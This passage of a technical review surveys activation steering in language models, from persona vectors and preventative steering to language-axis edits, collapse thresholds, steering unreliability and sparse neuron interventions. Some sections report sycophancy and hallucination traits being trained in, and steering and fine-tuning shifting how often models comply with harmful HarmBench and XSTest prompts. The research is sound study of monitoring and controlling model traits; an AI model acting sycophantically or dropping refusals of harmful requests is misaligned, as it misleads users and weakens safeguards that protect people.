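All these methods require someone to collect contrasting examples. In 2025 Chen and colleagues automated this step with persona vectors, which need only a plain-language description of a trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The model answers questions under instructions to show the trait or to avoid it, and the persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the two sets of answers. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) combines 20 questions with 5 wordings of the instruction to get 100 answers for each trait.

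Projecting a model's hidden states onto a persona vector can be used to monitor the trait. Subtracting the vector from a trained model's hidden states suppresses the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the model the trait. Suppose that producing the training answers requires a hidden state 5 units further along the sycophancy direction. Training would normally change the weights to supply those 5 units. If the added vector already supplies them, training should change the weights less, and removing the vector afterwards should also remove the sycophancy.

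Chen and Arditi recommended this method because it preserved accuracy on MMLU. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also preserved refusal of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait scores from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training with preventative steering. The table shows the trait scores at the greatest strength, and how often harmful requests from the HarmBench test succeeded without and with steering:

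| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left | Harmful requests, sycophancy data | Harmful requests, hallucination data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 20% → 14% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 48% → 48% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering did little harm to general ability. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed, and the text stayed coherent. But steering only partly prevented hallucination, and the hallucination vector affected refusal far more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusal came at low strengths, where hallucination was still above 96%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data had eroded refusal and that steering partly counteracted this.

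The change happened to improve safety in this case, but the sycophancy vector had mixed effects. In Qwen2.5 14B, it left the HarmBench result unchanged, but compliance with unsafe prompts on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from the original models, before any fine-tuning. This reduced the traits to below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89%, except when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama, where it fell to 40%. The original models had much less of each trait to remove, so the result doesn't show that subtraction works better than prevention.

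*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard automatic extraction method finds no usable direction for some traits, although a related fine-tuned model sometimes provides one. When two traits appear only with steering, their vectors can interfere with each other. Vectors built for other purposes may also control a trait. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen.

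Most of this work uses open models, since outsiders can't edit the activations of commercial ones. Researchers at IBM and Apple helped develop conditional and per-token steering, but tested both on openly available models. A 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues is an exception. According to *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, they recovered directions for emotions from differences in means, and steering along them changed which option the model chose in forced-choice tests. This is evidence that the directions causally influence a commercial model's behaviour, though Panickssery and colleagues' refusal vector also changed choices between fixed options while barely affecting written answers.

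### Steering the output language

Language is a convenient property for testing whether what can be read from a model can also be controlled, because a program can check the result without a judge model. Earlier work had shown that probes can read the language of a text from hidden states. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested whether the same information controls which language a model writes, using seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each layer, Srivastav applied PCA to sentences in two languages and kept the component that best separated them.

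Adding this direction at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 2B raised the share of Chinese characters in its answers to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same size. Steering from Chinese towards English cut the share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random direction left it at 86.6%. Steering also worked between Chinese and Spanish.

The results differed when Srivastav ablated the axis by setting the hidden state's position on it to the average of the two languages. In the early and middle layers, the share of Chinese stayed close to 89%, but at layer 24, the last, it fell to 17.6%. Steering along the axis can therefore affect the model in layers where the model doesn't depend on that axis. Srivastav concludes that the axis is only one part of how the model represents language.

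The best layers differed between models, language pairs and directions of change, so there was no general "language layer". Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight comparisons that involved English. In Qwen 3.5 9B, 82.5% of outputs across all settings switched from Chinese to English without becoming repetitive, compared with 6.6% from English to Chinese. Steering between Chinese and Spanish showed no consistent imbalance.

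Srivastav also measured what a change of language does to reasoning, using 200 easy science questions and Qwen 3.5 2B:

| Condition | Reasoned in Chinese | Gave a valid answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| Prompted to use Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With moderate steering, 92.5% of the model's valid answers were correct, so most of the drop in accuracy came from broken formatting rather than worse reasoning. Strong steering would appear perfect if only the language were measured.

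The PCA direction also did better than contrastive activation addition when both changed the hidden state by similar amounts. Its success rate was 24.5% from English to Chinese and 47.5% from Chinese to English, compared with 11.2% and 25.2% for contrastive activation addition. The difference in means, which contrastive activation addition uses, usually does better, and this result comes from one model and one pair of languages. At a well-chosen setting, steering from English to Chinese succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 83% for prompting and 95% for both together.

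## Intervention strength, breakdown of the text and reliability

When Srivastav steered a small Qwen model strongly towards Chinese, the model reasoned entirely in Chinese and gave no valid answers. An edit that is too weak usually changes nothing. The useful strengths lie in between, and the width of that range differs between models. Even at a well-chosen strength, an edit that works on average can have the opposite of the intended effect on many individual prompts.

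### Why weak edits do nothing and strong ones cause repetition

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, studied when a single neuron can control a behaviour without ruining the text. The edit adds a multiple t of the neuron's write vector v to the hidden state r:

r′ = r + tv

Later blocks rescale the hidden state before using it, which discards its length and keeps its direction. Liu therefore measures an edit by cos θ, the cosine similarity between r′ and v. This depends on how the strength t compares with a budget B, the strength at which the added vector is as long as the hidden state:

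B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖ and g = t / B

Before the edit, most write vectors are nearly perpendicular to the hidden state. The hidden state and the added vector then form the two shorter sides of a right triangle, with lengths ‖r‖ and g‖r‖, and Pythagoras' theorem gives:

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

Liu's measurements in six models matched this formula to two decimal places. Suppose the hidden state has length 50 and the write vector has length 0.5, so that B = 100. The last column shows how closely the edited state still aligns with the original one:

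| Strength t | g | cos θ | Similarity to the original state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

When a steering vector is added at a strength of 5, later layers receive almost the same input as they would without it, so the output barely changes. At a strength of 500, they receive almost the same vector regardless of the preceding text, and the model repeats itself or produces scrambled text.

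Liu describes the useful range with two thresholds for cos θ. The behaviour changes when cos θ passes the trigger threshold, and the text breaks down when cos θ passes the collapse threshold. A neuron gives usable control only if its trigger threshold is lower than its collapse threshold.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model multiply when it should add. The model keeps adding until cos θ reaches about 0.3, then switches to giving the product. Its output begins to break down at about 0.75, close to the collapse threshold of 0.84. Ten random neurons from the same layer, with similar budgets, never caused the switch. Another neuron, in Qwen3 4B, switches the output from English to Chinese at a cos θ of about 0.32. A neuron that makes Qwen3.5 2B call simple sums "mathematically impossible" needs a higher value, about 0.6.

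Whether an edit triggers the effect also depends on how much text the model writes. The language neuron took effect at the first token when cos θ was 0.28, but took 96 tokens at 0.20. The arithmetic neuron never produced its effect before the eighth token, however strong the edit, so a test of only the next token would have missed it.

### How much room different models leave

To find the collapse threshold, Liu took 24 random neurons from each of six models and raised the strength until the text became highly repetitive. In the five Qwen and Llama models, this happened at an average g of 1.37 to 1.65, or a cos θ of 0.81 to 0.86. A trigger at a cos θ of 0.3 needs a g of only about 0.31, so the strength can typically rise four- or fivefold between the change in behaviour and the collapse. The collapse thresholds of individual neurons varied by roughly 30% around their model's average.

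Gemma 3 4B collapsed at an average g of 0.31, or a cos θ of about 0.30. A behaviour with a trigger of 0.3 therefore has almost no usable range in this model.

The likely reason is that one dimension accounts for nearly all the length of Gemma's hidden state. For example, a state of (100, 6, 8) has a length of about 100, but its last two coordinates together have a length of only 10. Adding a vector of length 31 to those two coordinates overwhelms them, though it is less than a third as long as the whole state. Across eight models, those with more concentrated hidden states tended to collapse sooner, but the correlation was not statistically significant. Phi-3.5 mini has a fairly concentrated hidden state and still withstood a g of 1.38.

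Gemma 3 also rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, which limits the effect a neuron can have through its own activation. In four neurons that Liu tested, even extreme activations raised cos θ to no more than 0.19. Raising it further required adding the write vector directly to the hidden state.

Ye and colleagues had more success steering Gemma 2 9B than Llama or Qwen with vectors built from examples, so these limits don't make the whole Gemma family hard to steer. Vectors built from examples may change behaviour at a lower cos θ than a single neuron's write vector does. Liu expects the same account to apply to steering vectors but leaves testing this to future work.

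### Forecasting which neurons will work

Liu acknowledges that the rule is nearly a definition, since coherent control already means that the behaviour changes before the text collapses. The rule is useful only if researchers can predict the thresholds before they intervene. Liu predicted the collapse threshold from the model's weights and one pass over ordinary text, with a correction for each model family, and estimated the trigger from the type of behaviour.

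On 15 held-out neurons, the predicted collapse threshold was off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 for neurons outside the last fifth of the layers. The method correctly predicted whether a neuron would have a usable range for 11 of the 15, but always guessing "yes" would have been right for 10. The method can estimate when text will collapse, but there is little evidence that it can identify which neurons will give control.

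Some of the neurons that gave control had very low gradient scores. The language neuron was in the bottom few percent by gradient, yet intervening on it switched the output language for all 12 test prompts. In Qwen2.5 3B, none of four known controlling neurons ranked in the top 20 by gradient score. A search that compared activations on contrasting prompts, then filtered out neurons likely to collapse the text, found all four. Liu had originally used contrasting prompts to find controlling neurons, so the comparison may favour that search.

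The gradient missed these neurons because they have little effect until the change is large. Liu tested only this local gradient, and integrated gradients might do better.

### Why zeroing a neuron is usually a small edit

Liu's account suggests why zeroing neurons so often has little effect, but this is an inference because the experiments added write vectors and did not systematically test zeroing. Setting an activation m to zero subtracts mv from the hidden state, so the size of the edit is |m| / B. If m is 2 and B is 100, the size is 0.02, far below the 0.31 that a trigger of 0.3 requires. In most cases the hidden state had almost no alignment with the write vector before the edit, so there was little for zeroing to remove. Liu also describes ablation as a small dose when discussing another study.

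Ablation is sometimes a much larger change. Two neurons had activations so large relative to their budgets that cos θ was 0.24 and 0.36 before any edit. Super weights, which are individual weights whose removal can ruin a model, account for 95% to 99% of the hidden state's length at the start of a text. The strength needed to start a behaviour may also differ from the amount that must be removed to stop one.

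Zeroing many neurons can change the hidden state substantially, depending on where their write vectors point. Suppose 100 neurons each contribute 1% of the hidden state's length. Removing them all changes the state by √100 × 1% = 10% of its length if their contributions are perpendicular to one another, and by 100% if they all point the same way.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average effect can hide large differences between prompts, including prompts on which steering backfires. If steering raises the target answer's score by 3 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 40%, the average is still a rise of 1.

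Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for this variation in contrastive activation addition. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of two-option questions, each set about a different behaviour. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how quickly the model's preference for the answer that matched the behaviour grew with strength. A negative slope meant steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

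For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely across prompts, and some were negative. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the prompts. For some, the prompts formed two separate clusters, which suggests that the vector's effect depended on something other than the behaviour.

The answer format explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training questions so that A and B matched the behaviour equally often, but the vector for one behaviour still worked better when the matching answer was B, and the vector for another when it was A. Steering was also generally easier towards "Yes" than towards "No". These biases explained much of the variation for some behaviours, but most of it remained unexplained for others.

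Tan and colleagues then changed the system or user prompt to ask for more or less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt mostly still worked well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, though the effects were weaker on average. Transfer tended to be worse when the new prompt greatly changed the unsteered model's behaviour, which is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't normally do.

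Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. That could mean some behaviours have no single direction in either model, or that some question sets mix several behaviours.

### Signs that a steering vector will be unreliable

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looked in the training examples for signs that steering would be unreliable. The study covered 36 question sets in Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

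One warning sign is disagreement between the training pairs. Because the steering vector v is the average of the pairs' differences, the average projection of those differences onto v is exactly the length of v. If all the differences have the same length L, their average cosine similarity with v is therefore:

average cosine = ‖v‖ / L

For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5 between the two. For the hardest behaviours, it was more than four times as long, which implies an average cosine below 0.25. Behaviours with higher cosines tended to show larger steering effects and had fewer prompts move the wrong way.

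Disagreement also shortens the steering vector, because opposing differences cancel. At the same strength, the edit is therefore smaller for the inconsistent behaviours. This may explain some of their weaker average effect, but it would not by itself explain why so many prompts moved the wrong way.

The other sign is overlap between the two sets of hidden states. Braun projected them onto the steering direction and measured the gap between the two means relative to the spread:

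d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

If the means are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in both sets gives d′ = 4, while a standard deviation of 2 gives d′ = 1, and the sets overlap a lot. Steering was also more reliable when d′ was higher. For a behaviour that was hard to steer, a trained classifier could still separate the two sets almost completely along another direction. The two answers therefore differed in the model's hidden states, but not clearly along the direction used for steering.

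Braun also tried to improve the vectors by changing the training prompts, for example by adding instructions or worked examples. The seven versions produced quite different vectors, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but none was consistently better. Instructions and examples made the training differences agree much more closely without making steering more reliable. Agreement is therefore limited as a warning sign. It may be useful for comparing behaviours under one prompt format, but adding the same instruction to every pair can create agreement that has little to do with the questions.

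Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found that the source of the vector mattered a lot. They scored written answers and searched for the best layer and strength, whereas Braun scored choices between fixed options at one layer and mostly at one strength. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), a shorter paper on Braun's experiments, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues expect the results to carry over to other methods that add a constant vector. They are less sure about methods that also multiply the hidden state by a matrix.

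### The same method in many models

Most steering methods were developed through experiments on only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The methods included function vectors, which add the average outputs of selected attention heads, and task vectors, which replace the last token's hidden state at one layer with a hidden state from a prompt that contains examples.

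The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. For each combination of model and task, Da Silva and colleagues compared accuracy under steering with accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows how many combinations reached a given share of the five-example accuracy:

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
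| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even the default row uses the best layer for each combination. The "best settings" row also uses the best strength between 0.5 and 64 and the best number of heads between 2 and 1,024. These results are therefore optimistic, but about half of the combinations still fell short of 90%.

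The large gain from searching shows that some of the failures came from poor settings. A sum of a few heads' outputs can be short compared with the hidden state, so a strength of 1 may be too weak. The number of heads also mattered. In Mistral 7B, the function vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural feature that explained the differences between models. Instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions with function vectors but worse with task vectors. A third method, DoLa, which compares the predictions of early and late layers, clearly improved truthfulness in the original Llama 7B but did little for most of the other nine models. The agreement Tan and colleagues found between two models is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in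 a third.

### Measuring more than the chosen answer

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argue that a good evaluation should use open-ended prompts, account for token probabilities, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include the unsteered model as a baseline.

An example with a corrigibility vector shows why tests of steering need open-ended prompts. Llama 2 7B Chat, steered with this vector, authorised a change to a more formal tone when it had to choose between two answers. When asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

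Token probabilities can show a near tie that a single answer hides. Pres and colleagues steered the model towards short-term rewards and asked whether it would take a new car now or a better one in a year. It chose to wait, which made steering seem to have failed, but the tokens "latter", which meant waiting, and "immediate" both had a probability of 0.39. With random sampling, the model would have chosen the immediate reward about as often as the delayed one.

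They therefore measured how steering changed the likelihood of prepared answers. GPT-4 wrote one answer that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it for each of 50 open-ended prompts. The table shows the changes in rescaled log-likelihood, for the quarter of answers in each group where the unsteered model's preference was weakest:

| Edit | Change for matching answers | Change for opposing answers |
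|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Hallucination vector subtracted | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Hallucination vector added | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Corrigibility vector added | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Short-term reward vector added | −0.02 | −0.05 |

An effective edit should make answers that show the target behaviour more likely and opposing answers less likely. Inference-time intervention, which shifts selected attention heads, did both. The short-term reward vector made both kinds of answer less likely, but it reduced the likelihood of the opposing answers more. This widened the gap between them, so a score based on the gap alone would count the edit as a success.

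Panickssery and colleagues had found much larger effects on written answers, including for corrigibility, with the same method and model. The likelihood test may understate the effect, because a steered model might express corrigibility in its own words without becoming more likely to produce GPT-4's wording.

### Whether steering reproduces what a prompt does

A steered model and a prompted model can give the same answer for different reasons. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, first built a case where an edit clearly changed the information a model was using. They trained language models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one, then edited the hidden state at one of these written states without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state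 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly.

They then tested function vectors on two ordinary tasks, turning verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. Each task had prompts with correct examples and prompts with the same answers shuffled. If steering recreates the effect of the correct examples, then copying the last token's hidden state from the correct prompt into the shuffled one should also work, and so should a steering vector only as long as the natural difference between the two prompts' hidden states.

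The table shows the gain in the correct answer's lead over an alternative, averaged over 64 new prompts per model. A score of 1 equals the gain from copying in the correct hidden state at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Edit to the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state copied in at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Steering vector at full size | 0.54 | 0.82 |

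The full-size vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering therefore worked by changing the activations at that layer far more than the examples did.

In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or made the answer worse, so the direction mattered. In Qwen, three other directions built from prompts or from another task scored between 0.61 and 0.67, at least as high as the correct past-tense function vector, while a random direction scored 0.18. Much of Qwen's response was therefore not specific to the past-tense vector.

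Shih and colleagues also added the vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it only a few layers later removed the task-specific effect, so the model had not yet formed a representation of the task that persisted without the vector.

These results cover one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The layers were also early (7 and 8), so the last token's hidden state may not yet have contained much information from the examples. Copying a single hidden state can work elsewhere, as it does with task vectors. In tests by Da Silva and colleagues, task vectors recovered at least half of the five-example accuracy in 69% of combinations at the best layer.

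## Choosing and adjusting neurons in sets

The toxicity and hallucination studies that got little control from neurons mostly ranked each neuron by what it writes or how well it predicts the behaviour, then zeroed the top-ranked neurons or scaled them all by the same factor. Several studies from 2026 instead scored units by their effect on the output, chose them as a group, or gave each one its own strength. They report much more control, in some cases from a few dozen units. Not all of these units are neurons inside the MLP, and the studies differ from the earlier ones in several ways at once, so working out which change was responsible takes some care.

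### A small circuit for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues found a small set of neurons, or circuit, that makes Llama 3.1 8B write "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". To test a set of neurons C, they replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages and measured the correct verb's lead over the wrong one, m(C):

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

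Completeness uses the same formula, but with C ablated and the other neurons left intact. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Suppose the lead is 5 in the intact model and 1 when every neuron is ablated. If the lead is 4.6 when only C is left intact, C has a faithfulness of 0.9. If the lead is 1.4 when only C is ablated, C has a completeness of 0.1.

About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, averaged over four kinds of sentence. Some sentences had a distracting noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The completeness result matters most for control, because it means ablating a tiny share of the model's 459,000 neurons removed nearly all of the preference that depends on neurons. One neuron at two token positions counts as two units, so this is a narrower edit than zeroing 200 neurons throughout a text.

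Earlier circuit studies mostly found neurons to be a poor choice of unit, but they used the coordinates of the MLP's output rather than the neurons' activations. A neuron's write vector typically has nonzero entries in all 4,096 output coordinates, so a signal carried by one activation spreads over thousands of numbers there. This may be why the circuit was a hundred times larger in those coordinates.

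A better score closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that many researchers use because they consider neurons too mixed to interpret. Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with a relative of LRP called RelP:

score = (activation on this sentence − activation on the matching sentence) × gradient

The matching sentence has the opposite grammatical number. RelP computes the gradient on a simplified copy of the model that treats parts of each nonlinear step as constants. Llama's activation function, for example, is x · σ(x). At x = −1.28 it outputs −0.28, but its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient would attribute none of the output to x. RelP holds σ(x) fixed at 0.22 and attributes 0.22 × (−1.28) = −0.28 to x.

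Multiplication causes a different error. If an output is 2 × 3 = 6, ordinary gradients assign each factor a credit of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 6. It also needs only one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients.

They still scored each neuron separately and took the highest-scoring ones. The small circuit is therefore evidence for better scoring, not for choosing neurons jointly.

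In a second experiment, they did edit neurons in groups, using a question that asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 neurons with high scores, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. They chose the factor for each group on a single question, so the results show what effects the groups can have, but not how reliable those effects are.

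A follow-up by Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, suggests that neurons are more likely to be good units in late layers than in early ones. Transcoders are separate networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few units active at a time. In 13 transcoders trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many units each matched a single neuron in both what they responded to and what they output. These matches made up 58% to 83% of the activity in late layers of Gemma 3 models, but were much less common in early layers.

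Neurons were about as easy to interpret as learned units when strongly active, but less so at lower activations. They also missed fine distinctions. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that detects it. For 76% of the phrases, the chosen transcoder unit was active on the phrase itself in the text that activated it most, but this almost never happened with neurons. A neuron edit may therefore suit a broad behaviour better than a narrow one, and an edit that affects only high activations should have fewer side effects than one that zeroes a neuron everywhere.

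### Choosing units that work together

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, chose units as a group. Each unit is one dimension of an attention head's output, and the three models they tested each have between about 70,000 and 147,000 units. They added to the units' values instead of setting them to zero.

The effect of making two edits together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, suppose the output is b × c, where b and c are both copies of an earlier activation a = 1. Adding 2 to a gives 3 × 3 = 9, a rise of 8. Adding 2 only to b gives 3 × 1 = 3, a rise of 2. Making both edits gives 5 × 3 = 15, a rise of 14, although the separate rises sum to 10. Gradients computed before either edit predict a combined rise of only 6. If we add 2 to b and then recompute the gradient for a, the prediction improves to 10.

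Attention and gated MLPs both multiply activations together, so the same problem can arise in a language model. Ernst and colleagues deal with it by repeatedly recomputing the gradient as the edit takes shape. They begin with prompts that contain ten worked examples of a task and prompts that contain none. For each unit i, they compute the difference dᵢ between its average activations on the two sets. They multiply dᵢ by a gradient much like RelP's to estimate how much adding it would help, and start with the n most promising units. The edit is:

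aᵢ′ = aᵢ + sᵢdᵢ, with at most n nonzero values of sᵢ

An optimiser then adjusts the strengths sᵢ to make the correct answers more likely on prompts without examples. At each step it can change a unit's strength or swap the unit for another. The search runs for up to 50 steps from each of ten starting points, which makes the method much slower than computing a difference in means.

One study looked for interactions among the 16 units in Llama 3.2 3B that an initial estimate ranked highest for translating English into French. Some of these units lowered the correct word's score when edited alone, although the estimate had predicted a rise. Editing pairs of units in different layers worked best when the two units were edited at different strengths. This is direct evidence against using one strength for all units, though from a small sample of units on one task.

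The main test used 12 tasks from the function-vector study. In six of them the answer is already in the prompt, as when the model must pick the fruit from three words. In the other six the model must produce something new, such as a capital city or a past tense. The table shows average accuracy without worked examples:

| Edit | Llama 3.2 3B, new answer | Llama, answer in prompt | Qwen3 8B, new answer | Qwen, answer in prompt | Gemma 3 4B, new answer | Gemma, answer in prompt |
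|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 28% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 12% |
| Function vector, best layer | 57% | 63% | 33% | 43% | – | – |
| 64 units, initial choice, one shared strength | 66% | 73% | 53% | 65% | 72% | 74% |
| 64 units, refined | 89% | 98% | 87% | 98% | 86% | 96% |
| 2,560 to 4,096 units, refined | 90% | 99% | 89% | 99% | 89% | 99% |

Editing 64 units, less than 0.1% of the total, worked almost as well as editing thousands. Between 4 and 32 units were enough for many tasks, and the edited model was often as accurate as the original model given ten examples in the prompt.

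The comparison puts function vectors at a disadvantage, because the optimiser trained the 64 strengths on correct answers, while a function vector is a sum of attention heads' average outputs. Ernst and colleagues chose the best layer for the function vectors, but Da Silva and colleagues had found that searching over the strength and number of heads also improves them a great deal. A steering vector trained on the same answers would have been a stronger baseline.

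Refining the initial choice added 14 to 34 percentage points with 64 units. The refined version could select different units and also give each its own strength. Ernst and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of the final units were not in the initial selection, but they did not measure how much each change contributed to the gain. Spreading the units over many layers helped only for small sets. With 64 or more, units from a single layer worked about as well.

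The edit is also closer to activation steering than its description suggests, because it amounts to adding a steering vector in each affected layer (apart from an extra rescaling step in Gemma 3), as Li and colleagues' shifts to attention heads do. In this case, the vector is built from a few of the model's own write vectors. The results support edits that are carefully trained and spread across the model, but they don't show that single units are better than directions.

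Ernst and colleagues also tested the method on AxBench, a benchmark that scores how well an edit works a given concept into otherwise normal answers. They used 500 concepts each for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. With as many units as the hidden state has dimensions, the method scored about as well as recent methods that steer along a trained direction. Its score held at 1,024 units but fell at 64 to roughly the level of older steering baselines. Writing about a concept throughout an answer therefore seems to need many more units than producing one correct word.

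Across the 256-unit edits that worked well for 150 concepts in the 9B model, related concepts tended to share units, but 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the edits. These common units probably do something general, such as making the model follow the edit at all, so a unit's presence in a successful set is weak evidence that it represents the concept.

### Helpful and harmful dimensions

A steering vector usually changes every dimension of the activations it acts on, including some that work against its purpose. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested this on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by editing one attention head in Llama 2 7B Chat. The unsteered model answered 70.5% correctly. Scaling the whole head's activations with SADI, an existing method, raised accuracy to 73.7%, while scaling just one of the head's 128 dimensions raised it to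 74.5%.

Editing other dimensions made the model worse. Editing four helpful dimensions together worked better than editing the best one alone, and adding two harmful ones to the four lowered accuracy. The best dimension alone beat the whole head by only 27 of the 3,270 questions, and it was the best of 32 tested, so its lead may be partly luck. The wide spread in results between dimensions is stronger evidence that editing a whole head mixes useful changes with harmful ones.

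Their method, AUSteer, needs a way to find the useful dimensions without trying them all. For each one, it counts the share r of contrast pairs in which the activation is higher with the correct answer than with a wrong one. A dimension with r = 0.8 is a promoter, while one with r = 0.2 is lower in 80% of pairs and counts as a suppressor with a score of 0.8. Counting avoids a bias towards late layers, where activations tend to be larger. The edit then scales the dimensions with the highest scores:

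x′ = (1 + αr)x for promoters, and x′ = (1 − α(1 − r))x for suppressors

The best values of α ranged from 8 to 100. With α = 15 and a score of 0.8, the edit multiplies a promoter's activation by 13 and a suppressor's by −11. Unlike zeroing, this reverses the sign of the suppressor's activation, and it changes both activations by many times their original size.

The table shows average accuracy on five tasks in common-sense reasoning and maths. AUSteer edited at most 100 dimensions, in either the attention heads or the MLPs. Its MLP units are coordinates of the layer's output, and not neurons in the sense used here:

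| Edit | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 58.5% | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| SADI, whole attention heads | 59.5% | 82.1% | 80.8% |
| AUSteer, attention heads | 59.6% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| AUSteer, MLPs | 61.3% | 84.0% | 81.5% |

The better version of AUSteer beat the best whole-head result by about 2 percentage points in each model. It also reduced toxicity slightly more than SADI in all three models, although in Gemma a method based on sparse autoencoders was marginally better. Feng and colleagues searched for the best α and number of dimensions for every task, and did the same for the other methods. When they chose these settings for Llama from only 100 validation examples, the average fell from 61.3% to 61.0%, so the result does not depend on an exhaustive search.

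Editing more dimensions worsened performance. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, Llama scored 70.8% unsteered, 82.8% with fewer than 100 dimensions edited, 73.2% with 500 and 70.4% with 5,000. Feng and colleagues conclude that only a small, relevant part of the model should be steered. Another possible explanation is their formula, which edits a dimension that is higher in 51% of pairs half as strongly as one that is higher in every pair, even though the first carries almost no information. With thousands of dimensions, the edit would consist mostly of large, nearly random changes. Yang, Sondej and colleagues had reduced toxicity by editing more than half of all neurons, but they changed each activation by only 1%.

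They also tried scaling down the least relevant dimensions instead of amplifying the most relevant ones. This raised COPA accuracy to only 71.6%, and it did worse than amplification on the two other tasks they tested. The comparison shows that removing irrelevant activity is not very useful, but it leaves open whether suppressing harmful activity would work better.

### A separate factor for every neuron

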